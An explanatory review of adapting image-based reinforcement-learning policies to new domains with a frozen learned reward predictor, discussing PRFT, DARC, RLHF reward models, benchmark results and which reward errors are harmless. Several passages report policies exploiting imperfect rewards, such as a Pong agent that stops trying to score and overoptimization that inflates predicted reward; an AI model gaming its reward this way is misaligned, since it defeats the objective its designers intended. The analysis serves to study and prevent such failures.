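# Fine-tuning reinforcement-learning policies in a new domain with a learned reward predictor

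## Adapting a policy where its true reward cannot be measured

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. This works well where the reward is easy to compute, as in a simulator or on mathematics problems with an answer key. Many programs are then deployed where nobody can compute the reward, and they often perform worse there. One remedy is to train a second program, a reward predictor, while the true reward is still available, and then use its estimates to continue training the first program in the new setting.

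*Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards* (Wang, Fang and Hager, 2024) studies a simple case in which a robot arm has to bring the tip of its gripper to a red disc on a table. The arm learns this in simulation, where the software can compute a reward at each step from the exact positions of the objects. On the real table, the only input is an image from a camera in front of the robot. The real image differs from the simulated one, and the arm sometimes moved to an edge of the table regardless of where the disc was. More training on the real table might fix this, but training needs a reward, and the exact positions used to compute it are available only in simulation.

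The simulator is the source domain, where the policy was trained and true reward, the quantity the designers want maximized, was available. The real table is the target domain. A policy that runs in the target domain without adaptation is a zero-shot policy.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means the joint angles of the arm and the positions of the gripper and disc. An observation is the part of the state that the program receives, here a camera image. An action is what the program does next, here a small movement of the gripper across the table. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions or into probabilities over actions. The same terms apply to a language model if the question counts as the state and the whole answer as one action.

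The policy's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now carries about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Because an action can affect rewards much later, many algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return from a given state or action. Some also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that training can reuse. Each step records what the program observed, what it did, what reward it got and what it observed next.

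Most work in this field uses one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) collects fresh experience, uses a critic to estimate which actions did better than expected, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common for language models, needs no critic because it samples several answers to the same question and scores each against the others. Soft actor-critic (SAC), common in robotics, learns from a replay buffer and adds an entropy bonus to keep the choice of actions varied.

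One more quantity measures how far fine-tuning has moved a policy from where it began. Suppose the initial policy moves the gripper left or right with equal probability, and the fine-tuned one goes left 90 per cent of the time. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) of the new policy from the old weights the logarithm of each probability ratio by the new probability:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

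Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the initial policy had gone left only 1 per cent of the time, the divergence would be about 3.8, because the new policy would mostly do something the initial one almost never did. The divergence does not measure whether the change was an improvement.

### Three kinds of domain shift

Any difference between source and target is a domain shift, and it matters a good deal which difference it is.

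When lighting, textures and camera angle change, the same state produces a different observation. Wang and colleagues assume that only the appearance changes, though a real arm can meet this assumption only roughly. The true reward function stays the same because it depends on the state, such as whether the gripper is on the disc, and not on how the scene looks. But a camera-based reward predictor has learned a mapping from images to rewards, and that mapping changes with the appearance.

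When the dynamics shift, the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of the differences between simulators and the real world, lists dozens of causes. For example, friction is hard to measure and changes over time, and a battery's voltage sags under load, so the motors deliver less torque than in simulation. The true reward function again stays the same if it depends only on the state the robot reaches, but the behaviour that earns the reward may be quite different.

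A shift in tasks or questions is harder to classify. If the reward is written as a single function of a question and an answer, that function stays the same while the questions change. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) treats reward this way in a grid world where a program moves coloured blocks on instruction. The program did as well on the 10 per cent of the 990 possible instructions held out of training as it did on the rest, but the held-out instructions recombined familiar words. When a language model is given a new mathematics problem, the rule "a correct answer earns 1" still applies, but the answer "12" may be right for the old problem and wrong for the new one. In practice, each new question brings its own reward function, and the predictor has to infer a part of it that no training example contained.

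Real cases mix the three kinds above. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) uses a finer division into gaps in observation, action, transition and reward. Its reward gap includes cases that the three kinds leave out, where the simulator's reward was already a poor version of the real objective. Even a perfect copy of that reward would then train the wrong behaviour.

### Why the reward goes missing

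In robotics, the usual reason the true reward cannot be measured is that it depends on privileged information, meaning data that only the simulator provides. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of camera-based manipulation, notes that simulators supply object and gripper positions, contact signals and goal variables. Aljalbout and colleagues add that the rule for ending an episode may also depend on such data, for example on exact collisions. Engineers can recover some of this data in a laboratory with extra sensors, but it would be harder to do so in every kitchen or warehouse where the robot may be used.

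*Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a dialogue system whose reward depends on its user's happiness. A supervisor can judge that in a limited set of training sessions, but not continuously after release. The difficulty is that training a policy requires many more reward measurements than evaluating one. Wang and colleagues could measure the real arm's success over 25 trials, which is enough for evaluation, but training requires a reward for each of thousands of small movements.

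For language models, the true reward often cannot be measured because the correct answer is unavailable. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it cannot look up the answer to a question no one has solved. For many other questions, an expert would need hours to judge a single attempt.

A modest number of labels can sometimes overcome these obstacles. *USER* (2026), a system for training robots directly in the real world, took its rewards from rules, human judgements or a learned success classifier, depending on the task. The classifier needed only about 1,600 labelled camera frames, with roughly three failures to every success, and on a peg-insertion task it trained a policy about as well as human rewards did. This result covers one task on one set-up, and the labels came from the place where the robot worked. If someone can collect such labels, there is little reason to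 transfer a predictor from another domain.

### Other ways to adapt

The most common approach is to prepare the policy before deployment. Data augmentation alters the training images, and domain randomization varies the simulator itself (textures, lighting, masses, friction, delays) in the hope that the real world will fall within the range. Aljalbout and colleagues credit randomization with contributing to some of the best-known results in robotics, including champion-level drone racing. Randomization needs no reward in the target domain. But someone has to guess the range beforehand, a wider range makes the policy harder to train, and if the guess is wrong, the method cannot use what the robot encounters after deployment.

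Self-supervised adaptation trains the network in the target domain on a side task whose answers are already in the data. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (2020), known as PAD, for example, trains it to predict which action led from one camera image to the next. This can help the network process unfamiliar images, but it gives no information about whether the gripper is nearer to the disc.

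A third approach leaves the practice in the source domain, where the true reward still exists, and corrects that reward for the difference in dynamics. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, called their version DARC, for domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers. They assume that source and target share their states, actions and reward function and differ only in what follows from an action. To the true reward they add a correction for each step from state s, by action a, to next state s′:

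Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

The correction is zero for a step that is equally likely in the simulator and the target domain. A step that is common in the simulator but rare in the target gets a penalty, so the policy stops relying on behavior that only works in the simulator. The formula comes from minimizing the KL divergence of the policy's experience in the simulator from high-reward experience under the target's dynamics.

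The two probabilities are unknown, but DARC does not need them separately. It trains two classifiers to predict which domain a step came from. The first takes s, a and s′, and the second takes only s and a. Δr is the first classifier's log-odds for "target" minus the second's. If the second gives the target a probability of 50 per cent and the first gives it 10 per cent, Δr is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds corrects for some states and actions being more common in one domain. Performance fell considerably when the researchers left that classifier out.

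The robot takes about one step in the target domain for every ten in the source, but the target steps train only the classifiers. The policy learns from source experience alone, and no one has to measure a reward in the target. In an archery example, the practice range has a crosswind and the competition hall has none. Maximizing the corrected reward on the windy range produces an archer who shoots badly there but well in the hall. The harder tests used simulated robots with one joint disabled in the target domain, and a running robot that faced an obstacle its simulator lacked. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of training directly in the target, using a fifth to a tenth as much target experience.

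Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that if the best target policy's returns in the source and target differ by no more than a small set amount, DARC's policy falls short of the best return in the target by at most twice that amount. This condition limits the method, because practice in the source cannot teach a behaviour that only the target makes possible. The method worked best on tasks that the robot could solve in many ways in the source, some of which were impossible in the target. DARC assumes that the states are the same in both domains, so it does not address the red disc or the changed camera image, and its correction for dynamics cannot supply the answer to a new question.

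### Learned rewards and fresh labels

Replacing the true reward with a learned one is an old idea, best known from work on human preferences. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. It trained a reward predictor on their choices while training a policy on the predicted rewards, and it kept asking people to compare new clips as the policy improved. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. This method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots.

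People remain available in that loop throughout training. When a policy drifts into behaviour that its predictor scores inaccurately, the usual response is to collect new preference labels after some rounds of training, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. This takes time and money, but it is generally possible. A policy in a target domain without reward must rely on what its predictor learned before the move.

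Earlier work suggested that a learned reward predictor might still be useful in a new domain. Finn and colleagues regressed a reward function on labelled settings and used it to train a policy in unlabelled ones. This often worked better than transferring the policy unchanged, because a reward function is less entangled with the rest of the environment, but their own method, which kept updating the reward on unlabelled experience, did better still. They also drew both sets of settings from the same distribution, which is an easier test than moving from a simulator to a physical table. Bahdanau and colleagues reasoned that a reward model, which represents what should be done, should carry over more readily than a policy, which represents how to do it. They used a frozen reward model, one that was no longer updated, to fine-tune a policy after changing the physics of their grid world.

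*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) seems to take the opposite view, calling distributional shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. The two positions are probably compatible. A reward predictor may fail less often than a policy, but a failing policy can be fine-tuned with an accurate predictor, whereas fixing a failing predictor usually requires new labels.

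### Two sources of prediction error

When fine-tuning begins, the policy is still the zero-shot policy, so any errors the predictor makes in scoring its behaviour come from domain shift. For instance, glare from a real lamp may lower every score. As the policy changes during fine-tuning, it reaches states and produces answers that the zero-shot policy never did, and the predictor has to score those too. This policy-induced shift would occur even if the source and target domains were identical.

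A reward predictor can fail even when the domain stays the same, because the policy changes which situations it encounters as it learns. Christiano and colleagues trained a predictor for the video game Pong on comparisons gathered only at the start, then let the policy keep learning in the same game. The predictor captured only part of the true reward, and some of the resulting players avoided losing points but did not try to score, repeating the same volley indefinitely.

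More data of the original kind does not by itself remove the problem. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons between answers from the initial language model. The reward model cannot reproduce human judgement exactly, so the best fit is the one that is accurate on the answers the initial language model tends to give. Once the policy gives different answers, a different reward model would fit best, and standard training on the old comparisons does not find it. Their remedy keeps the old comparisons and labels but gives more weight to those whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce than the initial model was. With enough data, this weighted training approaches the best fit for the new policy. In a related field, *Mitigating Distribution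 Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) also separates two sources of shift: errors in a learned model of the environment, and the gap between the policy that gathered the data and the one now in training.

The two sources of error need different checks. To estimate how badly domain shift has damaged a predictor, one can run the zero-shot policy in the target domain, have people score a few dozen attempts, and compare their scores with the predictor's. That test covers only behaviour the policy already shows. A predictor can do well on it and still reward the policy later in training while true performance falls, which is known as overoptimization. Without labels for the policy's new behaviour, the predicted reward will look like progress.

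## Fine-tuning with a frozen reward predictor after a change of appearance

On the red-disc task, Wang and colleagues trained the policy further on predicted rewards, a method they call Predicted Reward Fine-Tuning (PRFT). Finn and colleagues had tried the same reward regression in 2016, on tasks where masses, obstacles and target positions varied. PRFT is the simplest version of this approach for a change of appearance.

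### How PRFT works

In the source domain, the policy acts and each step goes into a replay buffer as an observation o, an action a, a reward r and a next observation o′. SAC updates the policy on samples from this buffer in the usual way. The same samples train the reward predictor φ, a neural network that takes an image and an action and outputs one number, r̂. Training minimizes the squared error, averaged over the buffer:

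loss = average of (φ(o, a) − r)²

If the true reward is 0.8, a prediction of 0.7 adds 0.01 to the loss and a prediction of 0.5 adds 0.09, so large errors dominate. The predictor needs no extra experience because it learns from rewards produced while training the policy. The buffer fills throughout training, so the predictor learns from the policy's poor early attempts as well as its better later ones.

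PRFT then freezes the predictor and moves to the target domain, where it repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts and records o, a and o′, with no reward.
2. The frozen predictor computes r̂ = φ(o, a).
3. The completed step (o, a, r̂, o′) goes into a new replay buffer.
4. SAC updates the policy on samples from that buffer, treating r̂ as the true reward.

Because the predictor is frozen, any mistake it makes about the new images persists throughout fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues chose SAC partly because its entropy bonus gives some protection against a misspecified reward.

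The method requires thousands of steps of practice in the target domain with a policy that still performs badly. This is tolerable for an arm reaching across a table, but would be much less so for a car.

### Why the predictor might survive when the policy fails

The policy and the reward predictor are trained on the same source images and then applied to the same unfamiliar ones, so it is not obvious why the predictor should remain usable when the policy fails. Wang and colleagues give two reasons.

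Wang and colleagues first argue that a policy's errors accumulate. Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a mistake at each step of a 100-step episode, and a single mistake puts it in an unfamiliar state from which it never recovers. On average it then loses about 37 of the 100 steps. In a 200-step episode it loses about 114, roughly three times as many for twice the length. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell that the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. A reward predictor with the same 1 per cent error rate misjudges on average only one step of the 100-step episode, because its output does not change what the camera sees next.

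This argument is sound when the predictor scores a fixed policy. It is weaker once SAC trains on the scores, because the policy may learn to repeat steps that the predictor overrates. Random errors partly average out over many samples, as Wang and colleagues point out, but an error that recurs whenever the gripper is in one corner of the table does not.

The second reason is an observation about the form of the error. Wang and colleagues ran a trained policy on a task in which a simulated two-legged figure walks, and had the predictor score the same underlying states twice, once with the source images and once with a distracting video in the picture. The scores on the target images scattered more widely and were generally more conservative. But they still followed the true reward roughly along a straight line:

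r̂ ≈ k·r + b, with k greater than 0

With k = 0.5 and b = 0.1, for example, true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 become 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5. Good states still score higher than bad ones, and this kind of change does not alter the best policy. Errors in the choice of action are not harmless in this way. Wang and colleagues conclude that part of the reward error is harmless.

The observation comes from one task, and from states that an already trained policy visited. One can also fit a straight line through almost any cloud of points, and the scatter around the line can mislead the policy. The plot therefore makes it plausible that fine-tuning will start in a useful direction, but it cannot establish that the same line holds for states the policy reaches only after fine-tuning has changed it.

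### The baselines: DrQ, SVEA and PAD

Wang and colleagues compared PRFT with three earlier methods, all of which they ran on top of SAC.

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced DrQ, or data-regularized Q, where Q is the critic's estimate of the return from a state and action. DrQ pads each 84-by-84-pixel image by four pixels on every side and crops a random window of the original size, so the image shifts slightly each time training reuses it. The full version also averages the critic's estimates over several shifted copies. These shifts stop the network from overfitting and speed up learning in the source domain, but they do not resemble a new background. DrQ therefore shows how a policy with almost no preparation for the target domain performs in this comparison.

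SVEA, introduced in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021), uses much stronger distortions. Wang and colleagues used the variant that blends every training image with a random photograph. Such distortions can destabilize the critic, which learns by matching its estimate for the current step to a target made from the reward and its own estimate for the next step. If training distorts both images, the target fluctuates. SVEA therefore leaves the next image clean and trains the critic on clean and distorted copies of the current image, weighted equally. On the walking task with randomized colours, Hansen and colleagues report a score of 749 for SVEA with photograph blending and 520 for DrQ.

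PRFT starts from a SVEA policy, so its contribution is the difference between SVEA alone and SVEA with PRFT. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they also trained the reward predictor on the blended images. If they did, some of the predictor's resilience may come from the augmentation and not from any natural advantage of reward prediction.

PAD is the self-supervised method that adapts a policy by predicting actions from pairs of images. In *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, the policy network has two parts: an encoder e, which turns an image into a list of features, and a set of layers that choose an action from those features. A third part, h, looks at the features of two successive images and guesses the action between them. For continuous actions, the loss is again a squared error:

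L = (a − h(e(o), e(o′)))²

This is an inverse-dynamics objective because it infers an action from its result. If the task were instead to predict the next features from the current ones, an encoder could solve it perfectly by giving every image the same features. During source training, PAD minimizes the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus a multiple of L. In the target domain, it minimizes only L, taking one gradient step after each action. These steps update the encoder and h, but not the layers that choose the action.

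PAD improved performance in 31 of the 36 environments in its original tests, but *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) found that it performed poorly under strong visual distraction. The paper's explanation is that predicting actions does not push the features of new images towards those the policy was trained on.

Wang and colleagues added a control, SVEA plus an inverse-dynamics model (IDM), which trains on the side task in the source domain but does not adapt afterwards. Comparing it with SVEA plus PAD isolates the effect of adaptation.

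### Results in simulation

The simulated tests used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control problems. The tasks involve only three bodies: a finger that spins a hinged object, a cart that balances a pole or swings it up, and a two-legged walker that stands, walks or runs. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a perfect score is about 1,000. The policies trained in the plain version of each task. In the "easy" target domain, a video plays in the background, and in the "hard" one, video also replaces the floor. Wang and colleagues used four random seeds and 20 evaluation episodes. The table below gives their mean scores on hard video with standard deviations, and its last row is the unweighted average of the six means.

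| Task (hard video) | SVEA | SVEA + PRFT | SVEA + PAD | SVEA + IDM | DrQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 151 ± 118 | 193 ± 115 | 97 ± 67 | 107 ± 75 | 16 ± 27 |
| Cartpole balance | 303 ± 64 | 860 ± 198 | 254 ± 28 | 244 ± 23 | 214 ± 30 |
| Cartpole swingup | 376 ± 70 | 510 ± 289 | 181 ± 54 | 189 ± 45 | 169 ± 33 |
| Walker stand | 849 ± 64 | 904 ± 47 | 769 ± 176 | 764 ± 183 | 287 ± 103 |
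| Walker walk | 377 ± 172 | 560 ± 114 | 541 ± 212 | 556 ± 199 | 105 ± 75 |
| Walker run | 171 ± 40 | 154 ± 45 | 174 ± 36 | 173 ± 33 | 36 ± 9 |
| Average | 371 | 530 | 336 | 339 | 138 |

PRFT had the best score on five of the six hard tasks and five of the six easy ones. On easy video, the average rose only from 747 with SVEA to 790 with PRFT, because SVEA already did well there. Some of the ten wins were tiny. PRFT scored 826 against 825 on easy cartpole swingup, and 560 on hard walker walk against 556 for the IDM control, which had no practice in the target domain.

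Cartpole balance, which rose from 303 to 860, accounts for 58 per cent of the total improvement over SVEA on hard video. Without that task, the average rises from 385 to 464.

The spread between runs is also large. If the standard deviations describe variation across the four seeds, as seems likely, the standard error of each mean is half the figure in the table. The gain on cartpole balance is then about five standard errors, but no other difference between PRFT and SVEA, on hard or easy video, reaches two. Cartpole swingup, for example, improved by 134 points, with a standard error of about 150. The evidence for a general benefit is therefore that PRFT beat SVEA in ten of twelve comparisons, which would happen about 2 per cent of the time if each were a coin toss. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the easy and hard versions of a task are closely related.

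The clearest failure was on hard walker run, where PRFT lowered the score from 171 to 154. Wang and colleagues suggest that the predicted rewards may have been too inaccurate to guide fine-tuning. That is a reasonable guess, but this 17-point drop is also well within the noise.

On finger spin with hard video, Wang and colleagues measured a score of 151 for SVEA, whereas Hansen and colleagues had reported 335. Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025) list 307 in *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*. PRFT raised Wang and colleagues' score to 193, still well below the other two figures for SVEA alone. On the three other tasks that Wang and Hansen's papers share, their SVEA scores are within 20 points of each other, so the discrepancy seems confined to finger spin.

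PAD's adaptation made almost no difference, with an average of 336 on hard video against 339 for the control that never adapted. Both scored below plain SVEA, mainly because adding the side task to source training hurt performance on the two cartpole tasks. PRFT beat PAD by a wide margin, but the PAD policies were also worse before adaptation began.

A second set of tests used the Distracting Control Suite, which changes the background, colours and camera position. Wang and colleagues tested it at intensities from 0.1 to 0.5, and PRFT clearly outperformed the baselines in five of the six tasks. The largest gains came at 0.4, where the average score rose by about 50 per cent after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning and about 70 per cent after 50,000, when performance levelled off. At 0.1 and 0.2 the zero-shot policy already worked well and had little room to improve. At 0.5 the gain was smaller than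 at 0.4 because the predictor had also become less accurate.

Ten thousand steps is at least ten full episodes, which is little training for reinforcement learning. But the curves stop at 50,000 steps, so they do not show whether true performance would decline under much longer optimization.

Wang and colleagues did not compare their policy with one fine-tuned on the true reward, although the simulator knows that reward in the target domain. The gap between the two policies would have shown how much the prediction errors reduced performance. Finn and colleagues did run such a test for reward regression, on a task where a point robot had to get round an obstacle. The unadapted policy succeeded 65 per cent of the time. Success fell to 29 per cent after training on predicted reward and to 36 per cent after training on the true reward, so most of the drop came from the training and not from errors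 in the reward.

On the other tasks, fine-tuning with predicted reward always did worse than fine-tuning with true reward, and whether it did better than no adaptation depended on the task. It lowered success from 75 to 60 per cent for a two-jointed arm with varying mass, where true reward gave 80 per cent, but raised it from 56 to 73 per cent for a simulated cheetah jumping a wall, where true reward gave 86 per cent.

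### The test on a real arm

For the red-disc test on a UR-5, a common industrial arm, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulation-trained SVEA policy on the real arm, once with PAD and once with PRFT. An attempt counted as a success if the tip ended within 5 cm of the disc's centre. Over 25 episodes per method, the success rates were:

| Method | Success rate | Successes out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
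| DrQ, zero-shot | 0.32 | 8 |
| SVEA, zero-shot | 0.52 | 13 |
| SVEA + PAD | 0.48 | 12 |
| SVEA + PRFT | 0.68 | 17 |

The zero-shot result shows how much harder it is to transfer to a real camera than to a randomized simulator. On a very similar simulated task with a different arm, SVEA succeeded 89 per cent of the time when Hansen and colleagues changed the colours, lighting, background and camera position.

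PRFT's advantage over zero-shot SVEA is four successes. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 25 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 25) ≈ 0.14

The observed difference of 0.16 is barely more than one standard error. An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest loss to a very large benefit. If the true rates were 0.52 and 0.68, an experiment would need about 140 episodes per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. The calculation also ignores variation between training runs, which the simulated results suggest is considerable.

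A small number of trials is enough when the effect is large. In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm with artificially blurred camera images. A network that repaired the images raised success on one task from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The PRFT result on the UR-5 is encouraging because it shows that fine-tuning on predicted reward can run on a physical robot, but it is weak evidence of how much the fine-tuning helps.

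### Later work

No later study seems to have repeated the PRFT experiments or extended the method under that name. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar system, which is for laboratory robots and is built around a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real scene with realistic rendering. As in PRFT, both the policy and a frozen visual reward predictor move from simulation to the real robot. The simulator tracks contact, alignment and insertion depth, and uses them to label its images with completed events (such as a secure grasp) and progress towards the next one. The predictor learns from these labelled images and a small set of real images that people have annotated.

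TwinBridge also restricts how the robot can earn the predicted reward. A ledger credits each event only once, in the correct order, and credits progress only when it exceeds the best so far in that episode. A robot that pulls a tube out of its holder and pushes it back to the same depth earns no extra reward. PRFT keeps no such record and scores every step separately.

After at most 25 minutes of real-world practice per task, TwinBridge succeeded in 98 per cent of the final episodes across five tasks, including loading a centrifuge tube and using a pipette. A comparison without the simulation-trained policy is a better test of the predictor. The system still succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes, against 44 per cent for a similar learner rewarded only for the final outcome. These rates come from the last ten episodes of each of five tasks, so the difference is 46 successes out of 50 against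 22, much clearer than the one on the UR-5.

However, the conditions were easier than PRFT's because the predictor had seen annotated images from the target domain, a human operator could take over during training, and the reward included a term for the task's outcome. Sun and colleagues tested their predictor only on successful real trajectories. It recognized events with a 99.3 per cent F1 score, which balances missed events against false alarms, but this does not show how it would score a failed attempt.

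Other recent work on changed appearance has mostly adapted the image and left the policy unchanged. Fang and colleagues train a network to remove distortions and irrelevant background before a frozen policy sees the image. In one set of tests on hard video, their system scored 700 on cartpole swingup, 969 on walker stand and 941 on walker walk, where PRFT had scored 510, 904 and 560. The underlying controllers differ, so these scores are not a direct comparison of the two ideas. Unlike PRFT, the network also learned from matched pairs of clean and corrupted images, including images from this benchmark, so its designers had to know roughly what the shift would look like.

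Zhou and colleagues avoid matched pairs by training their image-cleaning network in the target domain. They use a frozen world model, a network that has learned how source images follow from actions, to check whether the cleaned images follow the same pattern. Their best results also use true rewards from the target domain. Without those rewards, the score fell from 773 to 145 on hard cartpole swingup and from 953 to 328 on walker stand. The rewards evidently provided information about which parts of an image matter, which the images alone did not. A predicted reward could in principle supply that information, but it would have to be computed from the same images that need cleaning.

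When practice in the target domain is too expensive or dangerous, adaptation may have to rely on a small set of recorded images. *Domain Adaptation with Adaptive Imagination for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes AIDA, a method that starts from such a set and uses a learned dynamics model to generate further, imagined experience. AIDA cuts off each imagined sequence once the sequence stops resembling the target data. Unlike PRFT, it never runs a partly adapted policy in the target domain.

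### When the prediction error is too large

PRFT's main weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that fine-tuning can make the policy worse when the reward predictions are too inaccurate. Predictions with smaller errors are still useful, but Wang and colleagues do not say how much error is too much, and the limit probably differs between tasks.

Predicted rewards do not reliably show whether fine-tuning is working. A low average in the target domain may mean that the predictor has only become more conservative, which is harmless, or that it can no longer distinguish good states from bad ones. A rising average during fine-tuning does not prove that the policy is improving either. Wang and colleagues leave detecting and correcting such cases to future work.

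## Which reward errors are harmless and how much the others can cost

To be useful for fine-tuning, a reward predictor has to rank policies in the same order as the true reward does, but its predicted values need not be accurate. Some errors leave that order unchanged however large they are. For the others, one can bound how much return the policy may lose, but the bound depends on assumptions that are hard to check in a new domain.

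### Errors that follow a straight line

On unfamiliar images, the predictor of Wang and colleagues gave scores that roughly followed a straight line, r̂ = kr + b, with k positive. Suppose the line holds exactly at every step, and every episode lasts T steps. Then

predicted return = k × (true return) + b × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

The last term depends only on b, γ and T, so it is the same for every policy, and the policy with the highest true return also has the highest predicted return. For example, with k = 0.5, b = 0.1 and ten undiscounted steps, true returns of 6 and 4 give predicted returns of 4 and 3. The simulated PRFT tasks meet the condition on length because their episodes have a fixed length.

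But k and b must be the same everywhere. Suppose a lamp halves the predicted rewards on the left side of a table and leaves those on the right unchanged. The predictions are still linear in the true reward on each side, but a spot on the left worth 0.8 now scores 0.4, while a spot on the right worth 0.6 still scores 0.6, so the policy learns to go right.

### Episodes that end early

A constant offset can do serious harm when the policy affects how long an episode lasts. If the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal and the episode ends, the best policy reaches the goal as fast as it can. If the predictor adds 1.2 to every reward, the predicted reward is +0.2 per step. Ignoring discounting, a policy that reaches the goal in 10 steps then has a predicted return of 2, and one that takes 100 steps has a predicted return of 20. Fine-tuning would teach the robot to avoid the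 goal, even though the predictions are an exact linear function of the true rewards with slope k = 1.

A smaller offset can also change the best policy. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A short route takes 10 steps and crosses rough ground, which adds a penalty of 5, while a smooth route takes 18 steps. The true returns are −15 and −18, so the short route is better. An offset of +0.5 per step changes them to −10 and −9, which makes the smooth route look better. A negative offset can instead favor ending the episode early. If a walking robot earns 0.5 per step until it falls, an offset of −0.6 changes the reward to −0.1 per step, and the robot gets the highest predicted return by falling at once.

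One remedy is to run every episode to a fixed length and keep scoring after the robot reaches the goal. With 100-step episodes and a true reward of 0 at the goal, the offset of 1.2 adds 120 to both policies' scores in the first example. The fast one then scores 110 and the slow one 20, which is the right order. This works only if the predictor adds the same 1.2 to the reward for images of a robot resting at the goal.

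### Scaling and the entropy bonus

SAC maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus, so scaling the reward changes the balance between the two. Take a single choice between two actions whose rewards differ by d, with a weight α on entropy. The best policy picks the better action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/α))

If the two actions are worth 1 and 0 and α is 0.5, the policy picks the better action with probability p = 0.88. If the predictor multiplies every reward by 0.3, the difference in value d falls from 1 to 0.3 and p falls to 0.65. The policy still picks the better action more often, but it picks the worse one about three times as often as before. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect here because the constant cancels out of d.

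Multiplying the reward by 0.3 has the same effect on the policy as dividing α by 0.3, so multiplying α by 0.3 undoes it. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, note that many popular implementations adjust α during training to keep the policy's entropy at a chosen level. In the example, such an adjustment would lower α from 0.5 to 0.15 and return p to 0.88.

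Language models usually train with a penalty on the KL divergence from the initial model instead of an entropy bonus. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty, in which the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the initial model times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight on the penalty. Halving every reward is therefore equivalent to doubling β. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change the best policy, and the constant can differ between questions. A reward model can therefore give every answer to difficult questions far too low a reward without doing any harm, as long as the differences between answers to the same question are right. These constants also cancel out in GRPO.

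### Potential-based shaping

A predictor can also reward progress without changing the best policy, as long as it takes the reward back when the progress is lost. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for a step from s to s′ to

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with the proof that this preserves the optimal policy. In the sum of discounted rewards, the +γΦ(s′) of each step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next. In an endless episode only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy cannot affect the starting state s₀. For example, let the potential be minus the distance to the red disc in centimetres,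 and ignore discounting. Moving from 10 cm away to 5 cm earns the robot 5 extra points and moving back loses 5, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

In an endless episode, a constant offset b is a special case of shaping in which every state has the potential −b/(1 − γ). If the episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and shaping is harmless only if this term is the same for all policies. One way to ensure this is to give every final state a potential of zero. A constant offset gives final states a nonzero potential, which is why it caused trouble when the robot could choose when to finish.

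Skalse and Abate also identify every reward change that preserves the ranking of all policies, for given dynamics and a given discount factor. They are positive scaling, potential-based shaping, changes that keep the expected reward of each state and action the same, and any combination of these. A larger set of changes preserves the best policy but may misrank the others. Preserving only the best policy is less useful for fine-tuning, where the reward has to distinguish better policies from worse ones while they are still far from the best. Both results hold for one set of dynamics, and two rewards inferred from the same demonstrations may stop being equivalent when the dynamics change.

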